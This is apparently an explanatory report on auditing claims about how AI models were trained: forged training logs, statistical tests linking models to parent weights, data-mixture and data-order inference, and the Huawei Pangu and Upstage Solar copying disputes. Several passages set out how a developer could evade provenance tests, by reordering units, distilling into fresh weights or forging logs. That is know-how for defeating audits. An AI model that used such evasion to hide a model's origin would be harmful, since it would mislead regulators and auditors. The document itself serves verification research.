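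With the methods known so far, forgers therefore have to choose between real records, which look normal but usually leave errors larger than rounding would, and constructed data, which can match the gradient closely but may not look real. A verifier needs access to both the data and the log to check for both problems.

### What a verifier needs to detect forging

To find a forged step, the verifier needs the weights before and after it, the exact batch and the training settings. It also needs the type of chip and the number format, because these determine how much error to expect. Suliman and colleagues assume a verifier who can repeat every step, but concede that this may be impossible for large models trained on web-scale data. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained for 1.1 million steps, and saving its 16-bit weights after each one would take about 70 petabytes. With fewer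 checkpoints, the verifier has to repeat many steps in a row, and rounding errors build up.

An inspector who has only the finished weights cannot do any of this, because they have no recorded steps to repeat. They may still find traces of particular data in the weights, but they cannot use numerical errors to reject a false account of the training.

Forging affects claims about data much more than claims about compute. A forged log has the same number of steps and the same batch size as the real one, so the 6ND rule gives the same training compute for both. A developer therefore cannot make a large run look small by replacing the data in its log.

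## Traces of parent models and training data that weights keep

Llemma, a language model for mathematics, descends from Meta's Llama 2 by way of Code Llama, a version trained further on programming text. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) puts the training since Llama 2 at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 per cent of what Llama 2's own training used. The paper's statistical test still identifies Llemma and Llama 2 as related from their weights alone. If the models were unrelated, the probability of a result this strong would be below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest positive number that standard computer arithmetic can handle.

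### How the independence test works

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim it tries to reject. Here the null hypothesis is that the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are statistically independent:

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂

Zhu and colleagues treat only the initial weights as random. Two models that start from different random weights therefore count as independent even if they train on the same data. A student model that starts from random weights also counts as independent of the teacher model whose outputs it learns from. Rejecting the null hypothesis of independence means one model inherited weights from the other, or both inherited weights from a common ancestor.

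The evidence comes from the order of the units in each hidden layer. That order is arbitrary when training begins, and ordinary training preserves it. Unit 17 of a fine-tuned model therefore still resembles unit 17 of its parent, while in an unrelated model the closest match could be anywhere in the layer. For each layer, the test works as follows:

1. Describe every unit by its incoming weights, and pair the units of the two models so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
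2. Measure how well the positions of the paired units agree, using Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / [h(h² − 1)]. Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, r is 1.
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability that a random pairing would give an r at least this high.

Fisher's method then combines the p-values from all the layers into one. With 10,000 units, random pairings give values of r with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.01, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be ten standard deviations above the mean.

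The p-value is exact because every pairing is equally likely if the models are independent, whatever data they trained on. This holds as long as at least one model's initialisation and training algorithm treat all units in a layer alike, as the standard ones do. A developer that knows how it trained its own model can therefore trust a positive result without trusting the maker of the other model.

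Zhu and colleagues test other measures of similarity, such as the distance between the weights, by shuffling one model's units many times and ranking the real value among those computed after each shuffle. With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot go below 0.01.

The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version. All 69 related pairs had p-values close to zero. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the rate of false alarms equals the threshold the inspector chooses, so a threshold of 5 per cent would produce about seven false alarms. A much stricter threshold would have avoided nearly all of them without missing any related pairs. Still, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ accounts only for coincidence, and the chance of a mislabelled file or a bug in the code is far higher than that.

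### Hiding the parent

Anyone who copies a model can easily defeat this first test by reordering the units. Zhu and colleagues use the term "constrained setting" for cases where nobody has done this. They designed a second test for the unconstrained setting, which allows deliberate evasion and changes of architecture.

In many current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, gate and up, and multiplies the two results. Someone who reorders the gate weights has to reorder the up weights in the same way, or the model stops working. The second test runs text through both models, pairs the units of one with the units of the other, first by their gate signals and then by their up signals, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If one model is a reordered copy of the other, the pairings agree whatever the new order is.

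This second test has no proven false-alarm rate. Two unrelated models might both learn units in which particular gate and up signals go together, and the pairings would then agree without any copying. In practice, the results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread between 0 and 1 about as evenly as true p-values would be, and every related pair scored 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or lower.

The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data, starting from different random weights. At four checkpoints, the second test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.027. The last would count as a match at the usual 5 per cent threshold, though it is far from the values for related models. These runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, and four results are too few to show whether the decline was more than chance.

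Zhu and colleagues simulated an attempt to evade detection by replacing one of the 32 feed-forward blocks in Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, with a randomly initialised block twice as wide. They trained the new block to imitate the old one, then repeated the experiment for each of the other blocks. The test still linked the retrained blocks to Llama 2. It also identified which layers of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B had probably supplied each layer of Llama 3.2 3B, a 28-layer model that Meta made by pruning the larger one.

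These results are the best support for the argument that disguising a model's origin leaves traces, at least when someone keeps most of the parent's weights. Neither Llemma's long further training nor retraining a block from scratch removed the traces. But the simulated evader changed only one block at a time, and nobody can list every transformation a cleverer evader might try.

The argument fails if a copier distils the parent into a network that starts from new random weights, because the null hypothesis is then true and a correct test should find nothing. As in the earlier examples, distillation can take as little as 1 per cent of the parent's training compute if the student is smaller. The test would presumably link DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 to Qwen2.5-32B, which supplied its starting weights, but it would not link the student to R1, whose outputs were used to train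 it to reason.

### Testing provenance from outputs alone

An inspector who can only send prompts to a model has to compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspected child and each candidate parent the same short random prompts and compare the first token of each answer. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, which almost any model would complete the same way. They measure the similarity of two models as the share of prompts on which both choose the same first token.

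The share of prompts on which two models agree is weak evidence by itself that one is the other's parent, because unrelated models also agree on many prompts. The tester therefore needs control models known not to be the parent. The tester reports a parent only if the child agrees with it significantly more often than with every other model in the comparison, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

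Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections totaling over 600 models. The first had models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the second had smaller, more varied ones. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parents that the tester found.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
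|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 per cent and recall 80 to 90 per cent. Precision falls as prompts are added because the test measures similarity, not descent. With enough prompts, even a slight extra similarity between two unrelated models becomes statistically significant. The tester's 5 per cent significance level limits only the risk of error from the random choice of prompts, not the risk that two developers trained similar models independently.

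The choice of controls matters even more. A medical model, for example, may be mistaken for the child of another medical model if all the controls are general-purpose. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 per cent for the larger models and below 10 per cent for the smaller ones. Precision was close to 100 per cent when the inspector was only checking a parent they already suspected.

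Heavy further training can also make outputs misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did, although the weights clearly showed the relationship. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the child's maker is not trying to evade the test, so their results provide little evidence about a Prover who deliberately changes a model's answers.

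### The mix of data used in fine-tuning

If the inspector knows the parent model, the difference between its weights and the finished model's can reveal something about the fine-tuning data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to estimate what share of the data came from each of several domains. The method needs the base model's weights, the fine-tuned weights and labelled examples from the source that supplied the training data.

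For example, suppose a model has two weights that start at (0, 0). Training on legal text moves them in the direction (1, 0), and training on news moves them in the direction (0, 1). Fine-tuning on three parts legal text to one part news moves them to (3, 1). Scaled to length one, this change is (0.95, 0.32). Its dot product is 0.95 with the legal direction and 0.32 with the news direction, which recovers the three-to-one ratio.

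In real models, the pushes from different domains overlap and change during training. WARP therefore measures them at 15 points on a path between the base and final weights, which stands in for the checkpoints the inspector does not have. At each point θₜ, the score of an example i is

mᵢ = ⟨−gᵢ(θₜ), v⟩ / ‖v‖

where gᵢ is the example's gradient and v is the direction from θₜ to the final weights. WARP averages the scores within each domain and converts them into shares. It can do so with a fixed formula or with a small neural network. To train that network, the inspector has to fine-tune the base model many times on known mixtures.

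Huang and colleagues tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 Small, language models from 2018 and 2019 with roughly a hundred million parameters each. They used 40 random mixtures of each of four text collections. The "domains" were categories within a collection, such as news topics or the star ratings of reviews. The table gives the average error per category in percentage points for the best version of each method.

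| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Guess equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Count examples that look memorised | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP, trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The trained version did best on both models, but on BERT the fixed formula did worse than membership inference, which counts examples that the fine-tuned model predicts much better than the base model does. On GPT-2, WARP's advantage nearly disappeared on the collection with ten categories, where its best error was 6.3 points, compared with 6.9 for guessing equal shares and 5.9 for membership inference. With a curved path instead of a straight one, even the trained version did worse than guessing equal shares on GPT-2.

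The trained version also had an advantage in testing, because the models it learned from and the models it was tested on were made with the same recipe. An inspector of a real model would have to guess that recipe. WARP's estimated shares always add up to 100 per cent, so if the inspector's list omits a domain, WARP will assign that domain's share to the others. Nobody has shown that the method works on large language models, which go through several stages of training on dozens of domains. WARP also can't recover a pre-training mixture unless someone kept the initial random weights.

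### The order of the training data

Language models predict text slightly better if they were trained on it late in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to test whether one model was derived from another. A developer takes passages from its own training data, measures the probability a suspect model assigns to each, and correlates those probabilities with the order in which its own model was trained on the passages. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model's probabilities can't depend on that order, so the test gives an exact p-value. The correlations are usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a correlation of 0.01 over a million passages is ten standard deviations from zero.

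Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸. The three models that were hardest to detect had p-values above 10⁻⁵ and had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. They typically gave the correct token less than a quarter of the probability that their base model did. This suggests that training a model enough to weaken the trace can also make it much less capable, although nobody had trained these three to evade detection.

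The test also exposed an error in a published training history. According to its documentation, one 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on data with duplicates removed, but the order test indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that it was trained on the version with duplicates. An inspector can therefore use the test to check a developer's declaration, but only with the data in its training order, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

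Traces of training order also appear in a model's activations. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model facts about invented names in six successive stages. A simple classifier reading the activations could tell first-stage names from last-stage names about 90 per cent of the time, including names the classifier had not trained on. After 30 more passes over all the data mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The classifier needs examples whose stage the inspector already knows. Repeating an old stage also moved its names to the "most recent" end of the order, so the classifier tracks something closer to recent exposure than first exposure.

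### Shared starting weights and subliminal learning

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which seemed to reveal whether two models share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a teacher model is told to love cats and then writes sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student had the same base model. They also proved that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in the teacher's direction.

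Later results make subliminal learning an unreliable test of ancestry. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base language models that did not share initial weights, data order, training text, size or architecture. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 before training. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with the teacher's base model got better at counting letters after training on answers unrelated to that task, while a student from the Nemotron family did not.

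Strong transfer therefore still suggests a shared base model, but its absence shows very little. Nief and colleagues found that transfer vanished when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. An inspector who holds both sets of weights would do better to run the independence test.

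Subliminal training can also leave a trace in the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the acquired trait from the student's adapter, without the teacher's data, but the method needs the base model for comparison.

### Optimisers, datasets and lucky guesses

An inspector can infer some training details from a single model's weights if they have many other models to learn from. For *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 small image networks with random combinations of settings, then trained classifiers to infer the settings from the weights. The classifiers could predict the dataset, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the initialisation method and the activation function fairly accurately, but not the batch size. They could still infer a good deal from only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5 per cent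 of a typical network.

The classifiers only had to choose among three optimisers and five datasets. They were trained on thousands of networks made with each option, and no network had more than about 390,000 weights. No comparable collection of large language models exists, because training thousands of them would cost far too much.

A general-purpose language model might not need such examples. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and name the game the network had learned to play. In November 2026, Ahmed tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. The model was given the weights of image networks with about 125,000 parameters as plain text, and it had no tools and no way to run the networks.

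Claude correctly identified the small-photograph dataset CIFAR-10 as the training data for two networks, with 90 and 92 per cent confidence. Ahmed then moved the vehicle categories to different outputs. Claude found which outputs now belonged together but named them according to CIFAR-10's usual order, and its interpretations of nine pairs of categories were all wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights within each layer, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, at 45 per cent confidence. It also gave that answer for networks trained on photographs of fast food. It mistook a highly accurate network for satellite images for one trained on animals, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

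The correct answers therefore came at least partly from Claude's knowledge of which datasets are popular. Most of these experiments were single runs of one model, so they do not rule out better performance with tools. But they show that a correct guess about a dataset is weak evidence when the dataset is famous. Scrambling the weights is an easy check, because an answer that stays the same afterward can't depend on how the weights were arranged.

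### From traces to training compute

Claude did recover one number directly related to the amount of training. Ahmed had stopped some networks after three updates, and Claude estimated the count at about three from the running averages they store. Each update keeps 90 per cent of the old average, so after three updates the starting value still has a weight of 0.9³, or 73 per cent. After 100 updates, its weight is below 0.003 per cent and the count can no longer be recovered. Large language models train for far more than 100 updates, and most use a form of normalisation that stores no such averages.

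The independence test can raise the minimum estimate of a model's lineage compute by helping to show that the model descends from another. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which the 6ND rule converts to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. An inspector who knows that Llemma descends from this model can conclude that Llemma's lineage compute is at least that much. This bound relies on Meta's token count. It also requires release dates or other evidence of which model came first, because the test does not show the direction of descent.

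The same finding lowers the bound on marginal compute, since Llemma's developers did not have to supply the compute used to train Llama 2. The p-value does not measure how much training they added. It was too small for the computer to represent both for Vicuna, a lightly fine-tuned chat model, and for Llemma, which was trained on an additional 750 billion tokens.

WARP has the same limitation because it estimates proportions, not quantities. A mixture of 75 per cent legal text and 25 per cent news could contain 5,000 examples or 5 billion. The order test comes closest to supporting a token count, because a strong correlation throughout a declared sequence is good evidence that the model, or an ancestor, trained on it. But the developer has to supply the sequence, and a match does not show that the sequence is complete.

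## The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub alleged that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of training it from scratch. Huawei denied this. Only Huawei had the records of how Pangu Pro MoE was trained, so outsiders had to argue from the two models' published weights.

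### The accusation and the denial

The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six authors from a group called HonestAGI. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the unnamed person who posted the paper claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The main evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' attention weights. The post also cited a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's code.

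Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab also called it the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. On the copyright notice, the lab said that some basic components used open-source code from other language models, with the required notices (Zhang Yushuo, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, 2025).

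That answers the point about the notice well, because a developer can reuse code and still train its own weights. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-14B also lets others build on the weights if they give credit. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether Huawei described the model's history truthfully.

Soon afterwards, another anonymous post appeared on GitHub, by someone who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models. The writer alleged that another group in the company had continued training Qwen models and presented the results as Huawei's own. An insider could know things that comparing weights would not show, such as who made the decision. But outsiders can't question the writer or confirm that they worked at Huawei, so the post is weak evidence by itself.

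Alibaba had not commented by 7 July. By then the HonestAGI analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survived.

### How HonestAGI calculated the 0.927

Each attention layer has four main weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. For each kind of matrix, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in every layer. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B both have 48 layers, so this gives two lists of 48 numbers, a and b. The correlation between them is

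ρ = Σ(aₗ − ā)(bₗ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₗ − ā)² × Σ(bₗ − b̄)²]

where l is the layer and ā and b̄ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion. The results were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, which average 0.927.

Yoon and colleagues also checked models with known parents. The pattern barely changed when Nvidia fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, or when other developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for reasoning. It stayed similar when Alibaba upcycled its own 1.8-billion-parameter model into a mixture of experts, which is the closest parallel to the alleged history of Pangu. These checks suggest that the statistic detects real descendants, but they don't show how often it would wrongly link unrelated models.

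Critics on Chinese developer forums objected that standard deviations are not enough to establish copying. HonestAGI reduced each 26-million-weight query matrix in Pangu to one number, which discards almost all the information in the weights. Also, unlike the order of units, which Zhu and colleagues test, the spread of weights across layers might depend on choices that many developers make the same way, such as the optimiser and initialisation method.

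Smooth trends also easily produce high correlations. If the spread in one model grows in proportion to the layer number, from 1 to 48, and the spread in another grows in proportion to its square, the two lists have a correlation of 0.97, even though they share only the fact that both increase. HonestAGI assessed significance with standard p-values for correlations, which treat the 48 layers as independent observations. Neighbouring layers often have similar values, so those p-values can greatly understate how likely such a match is to arise by chance.

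### What unrelated models would have to show

The 0.927 correlation is informative only if unrelated models rarely score that high. HonestAGI compared twelve models, or 66 pairs. Most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7, but those within the Qwen family went up to 0.9.

Even if all 66 pairs had been unrelated and none had reached 0.927, the true false-alarm rate could still have been about 4.5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, when an event never happens in n independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about 3/n. The pairs also reuse the same twelve models, so they provide less information than independent pairs would. Showing a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent pairs with no false alarms.

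A fair baseline would compare models from different developers that are similar to Pangu and Qwen in size, depth and training methods. Pairs with equal numbers of layers would be preferable, because HonestAGI stretches the shorter list by interpolation when the numbers differ. The testers would also have to set the threshold before looking at the disputed pair.

Chen, Shang and Liu later tested the statistic in a study of more than 110 pairs of models, *Who Built This Model?* (2026). Pairs with a common base model scored high, as HonestAGI's argument requires. But the statistic could not reliably distinguish independently trained models from different-sized models in the same series. A threshold of 0.92 left substantial overlap between those two groups. Chen and colleagues had rescaled the scores, so their 0.92 is not directly comparable with HonestAGI's 0.927.

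Their replacement is closely related to the original. It measures each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which is nearly proportional to the standard deviation when the weights average about zero. But it covers the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices, which is presumably a large part of why it separated the groups better.

### A stronger test of the same two models

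In August 2025, Ruichong Zhang of Tsinghua University tested Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B with a method that looks for channels in one model that match channels in the other. A channel is one position in the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. Zhang's *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (2025) begins with the tables that convert tokens into these lists. The two models' vocabularies share 101,486 tokens, about two-thirds of each vocabulary, and both models represent every token with 5,120 numbers.

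The method finds the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's, then the reordering of channels closest to that rotation. Its score, c, would be 5,120 if the channels matched perfectly. For unrelated models, Zhang bounds the probability of a score at least this high by

p ≤ n! × exp(−c²/2)

where n is the number of channels. The factor n! allows for the method having picked the best of all possible orderings. With 5,120 channels, the bound gives no evidence of a relationship until c exceeds about 280. Pangu and Qwen scored 3,862, which gives a p-value of roughly 10^−3,222,000.

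That figure is too exact to take literally. The formula assumes that every rotation is equally likely for unrelated models, but Pangu's optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately and so does not treat all rotations alike. Zhang also warns that rounding errors could make the real p-value much larger. Even if the true score were half as high, the formula would still give about 10^−790,000, so rounding does not plausibly explain the match.

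Zhang's control experiments tested whether similar training text could explain the match between Huawei's and Alibaba's models. He trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models matched when they shared a seed, even if their data differed, but not when they shared only their data. The method also found no relationship between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with similar designs.

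The score also roughly indicates how much further training could have followed. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, it is 75 per cent of the maximum. Zhang's published p-values imply a score of about 71 per cent for Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which he describes as related by heavy continued training. They imply 99.9 per cent for Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Pangu therefore resembles Qwen2.5-14B about as closely as a heavily retrained descendant might, though the score can't be converted into a number of training tokens.

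Zhang reports similarly low p-values for the attention layers and the shared experts, which counts against the possibility that Huawei reused only Qwen's token tables and trained everything else from random weights. He cautions that his estimates for feed-forward layers are less accurate, because units in unrelated models may become similar during training.

Zhang concludes that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights. His result is much stronger evidence than the 0.927 figure, and anyone with both files can check it on an ordinary computer. It does not show which model came first, so Zhang relies on Qwen having been released about nine months before Pangu. It also does not rule out that both models came from a common ancestor, or show who at Huawei knew what.

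### The design of the two models

*Pangu Pro MoE* (Pangu Team, 2025) describes a model with 48 layers, 5,120 channels, 40 query heads and eight key-value heads. Qwen2.5-14B has the same four numbers, so its attention matrices would fit into Pangu unchanged. Huawei says its engineers simulated many designs, with 40 to 64 layers and 4,096 to 8,192 channels, and chose this one because it ran fast on Ascend chips. Other developers use similar dimensions, so the match in shape is weak evidence of copying.

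The feed-forward layers match less closely. Qwen2.5-14B's feed-forward blocks have 13,824 units, while each Pangu expert has 1,344, so the experts can't be copies of whole blocks. Anyone upcycling Qwen into Pangu would have had to cut the blocks up or select some of their units, which is possible. Huawei's new method of assigning tokens to groups of experts would work with either inherited or freshly trained weights.

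### What the two histories would have cost

Huawei reports 16.5 billion active parameters and 13 trillion pre-training tokens, in phases of 9.6, 3 and 0.4 trillion. The 6ND rule gives

6 × (16.5 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) = 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The report says Huawei used about 4,000 Ascend chips, each with a peak of 2.56 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At a quarter of that speed, pre-training would have taken 58 days.

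The compute an upcycled run would have used depends on how long Huawei trained the model after copying the weights. HonestAGI treated the declared 13 trillion tokens (15 trillion in its conclusion) as real training that continued from the copied weights, and argued that the Qwen pattern had survived it. If so, upcycling would have saved no compute over the declared run, although it might have produced a better model.

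The table compares this possibility with two shorter runs, one of 1 trillion tokens, chosen arbitrarily, and one of 5.1 trillion, the length of the Marco-MoE upcycling run described earlier. For lineage compute, the table adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen2.5-14B, based on its 14.7 billion parameters and the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for the Qwen2.5 family.

| History | Time on 4,000 chips | Marginal compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Lineage compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
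|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 13 trillion tokens | 58 days | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Upcycled, 1 trillion tokens | 4–5 days | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Upcycled, 5.1 trillion tokens | 23 days | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Upcycled, 13 trillion tokens | 58 days | 1.3 | 2.9 |

Depending on whether Huawei upcycled the model from Qwen, Huawei's own training could have taken anywhere from the full declared amount to a thirteenth of it or less. Lineage compute would be higher if the model was upcycled. Upcycling would also matter for Huawei's claim about its chips, because Alibaba's earlier training of Qwen would account for 55 to 94 per cent of the lineage compute in these examples.

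### Records that could settle the question

An auditor could use records of chip use to detect a run much shorter than Huawei declared. But the auditor could not use them to distinguish the first row of the table from the last, because both involve the same number of chips running for the same time. The auditor would need evidence from the beginning of training to tell those two apart.

The simplest evidence would be a log of the training loss. A model with random weights assigns nearly equal probability to each of the 153,376 tokens in Pangu's vocabulary, so its loss should begin near ln 153,376, or about 11.9. A model that started from Qwen's weights would probably begin with a much lower loss, even if its developers had to fill in random values for the tokens that Qwen lacked. But a developer could easily make up such a log.

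Early checkpoints would be more convincing. If Huawei started from random weights, the first checkpoints should show no relationship to Qwen2.5-14B. If it started from Qwen's weights, the early checkpoints should match Qwen more closely than the finished model does. An auditor would also have to repeat some of the training steps to confirm that the checkpoints led to the released weights. Huawei could give an auditor access to the checkpoints and data without publishing them.

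Huawei released the final weights, code for running the model and a technical report that lists the training phases, batch sizes and learning rates. It does not appear to have released training logs or early checkpoints, whereas Upstage showed logs when it faced a similar accusation in South Korea. Few developers publish such records, so their absence is weak evidence against Huawei. But Huawei's July denial came before Zhang's analysis and does not explain why so many of the two models' channels match.

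## South Korea's contest for models trained from scratch

South Korea's government pays companies to build national AI models on the condition that they train them from scratch. That condition led to two disputes in January 2026, during the first round of judging. Upstage, accused of copying a Chinese model, showed the public its training logs and checkpoints. Naver Cloud had stated in its technical report that part of its model used another developer's weights, and the government eliminated the company.

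### The contest and its rule

The Ministry of Science and ICT cut 15 applicants to ten after reviewing their documents, then to five after presentations, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research Team*. It announced the five teams on 4 August 2025, with 200 billion won of support, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected for National AI Foundation*. The ministry provides data and leased AI chips, and wants models that reach 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign ones. It planned to reduce the five teams to two by the end of 2026.

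The Korean technology outlet Digital Today reports that the ministry's guidance defines an eligible model as a domestic one whose developer does everything from design to pre-training. A fine-tuned version of a foreign model does not qualify. According to KoreaTechDesk, a startup news site, the ministry looks for technical evidence such as random initial weights and a complete, traceable record of training. Teams may use open-source code and published designs.

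The rule therefore concerns the starting weights and who trained them. It doesn't limit compute, so the ministry doesn't need an upper bound on the compute used, which finished weights can't provide. But the ministry still has to establish that no weights came from anyone else, and a developer can't prove that with the final weights alone.

The contest scored performance separately from originality, so a team could do well on performance and still fail on originality. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessment for 35 and user feedback for 25, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

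### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage's entry, Solar Open 100B, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. His evidence came from LayerNorm, a step that keeps the numbers passing through a network within a steady range. In both models, this step rescales the values, then multiplies each of the 4,096 channels by its own learned factor. Ko treated each layer's 4,096 factors as a vector and found that Solar's vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as GLM's.

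The measure he used, cosine similarity, is 1 for two lists a and b that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

News reports gave the similarity as 96.8 per cent. Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the original figure as 0.99 and explains why it was misleading.

LayerNorm factors usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive. Two lists of positive numbers that vary only a little around their averages always point in roughly the same direction, whatever the pattern of variation. Take two lists of four factors:

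a = (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1)

b = (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1)

Whether a factor in the first list is high or low does not help predict whether the matching factor in the second is. Yet the cosine between the two lists is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. Subtracting the average of 1 from every factor leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), whose cosine is exactly zero. The cosine after this subtraction is the ordinary correlation.

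For any two uncorrelated lists with positive averages, the raw cosine is

cos = 1 / √[(1 + vₐ²)(1 + v_b²)]

where v is each list's standard deviation divided by its average. If both lists vary by 23 per cent of their average, the cosine is 0.95. If they vary by 10 per cent, it is 0.99.

Sionic AI repeated the comparison with two controls. One was INTELLECT-3, a known derivative that its developers made by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air. The other was Phi, a Microsoft model with the same number of channels and no known connection to Solar or GLM.

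| Pair | Raw cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By raw cosine similarity, Solar is closer to Phi than to GLM, the model it supposedly came from. The Phi figures may come from the best-matching layers while the Solar–GLM figure is an average, but Solar and GLM also reach 0.99 in their best layer. The correlations separate the true derivative from everything else. With 4,096 channels, unrelated lists typically have a correlation of about 0.016 in either direction in a single layer by chance, so 0.01 is what unrelated lists would be expected to give.

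The revision also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Solar had inherited GLM's layers in order, Solar's layer 10 should resemble GLM's layer 10 much more than GLM's layer 30. The raw cosines were 0.948 for GLM's layer 10 and 0.941 for its layer 30. Over all pairs, the average correlation was 0.013 for matching layers and 0.011 for mismatched layers.

Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the factors, which average 0.3 to 0.4 in Solar and about 1 in GLM. Fine-tuning barely changed these averages in INTELLECT-3, so a model derived from GLM would have needed much heavier retraining to reach Solar's.

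Some of the revision's numbers conflict. It describes the Solar–GLM correlations as ranging between −0.05 and 0.05 across layers, but its table gives them a standard deviation of only 0.005. None of these figures is close to the correlation of the known derivative, so the conflict does not support the accusation.

### What LayerNorm cannot settle

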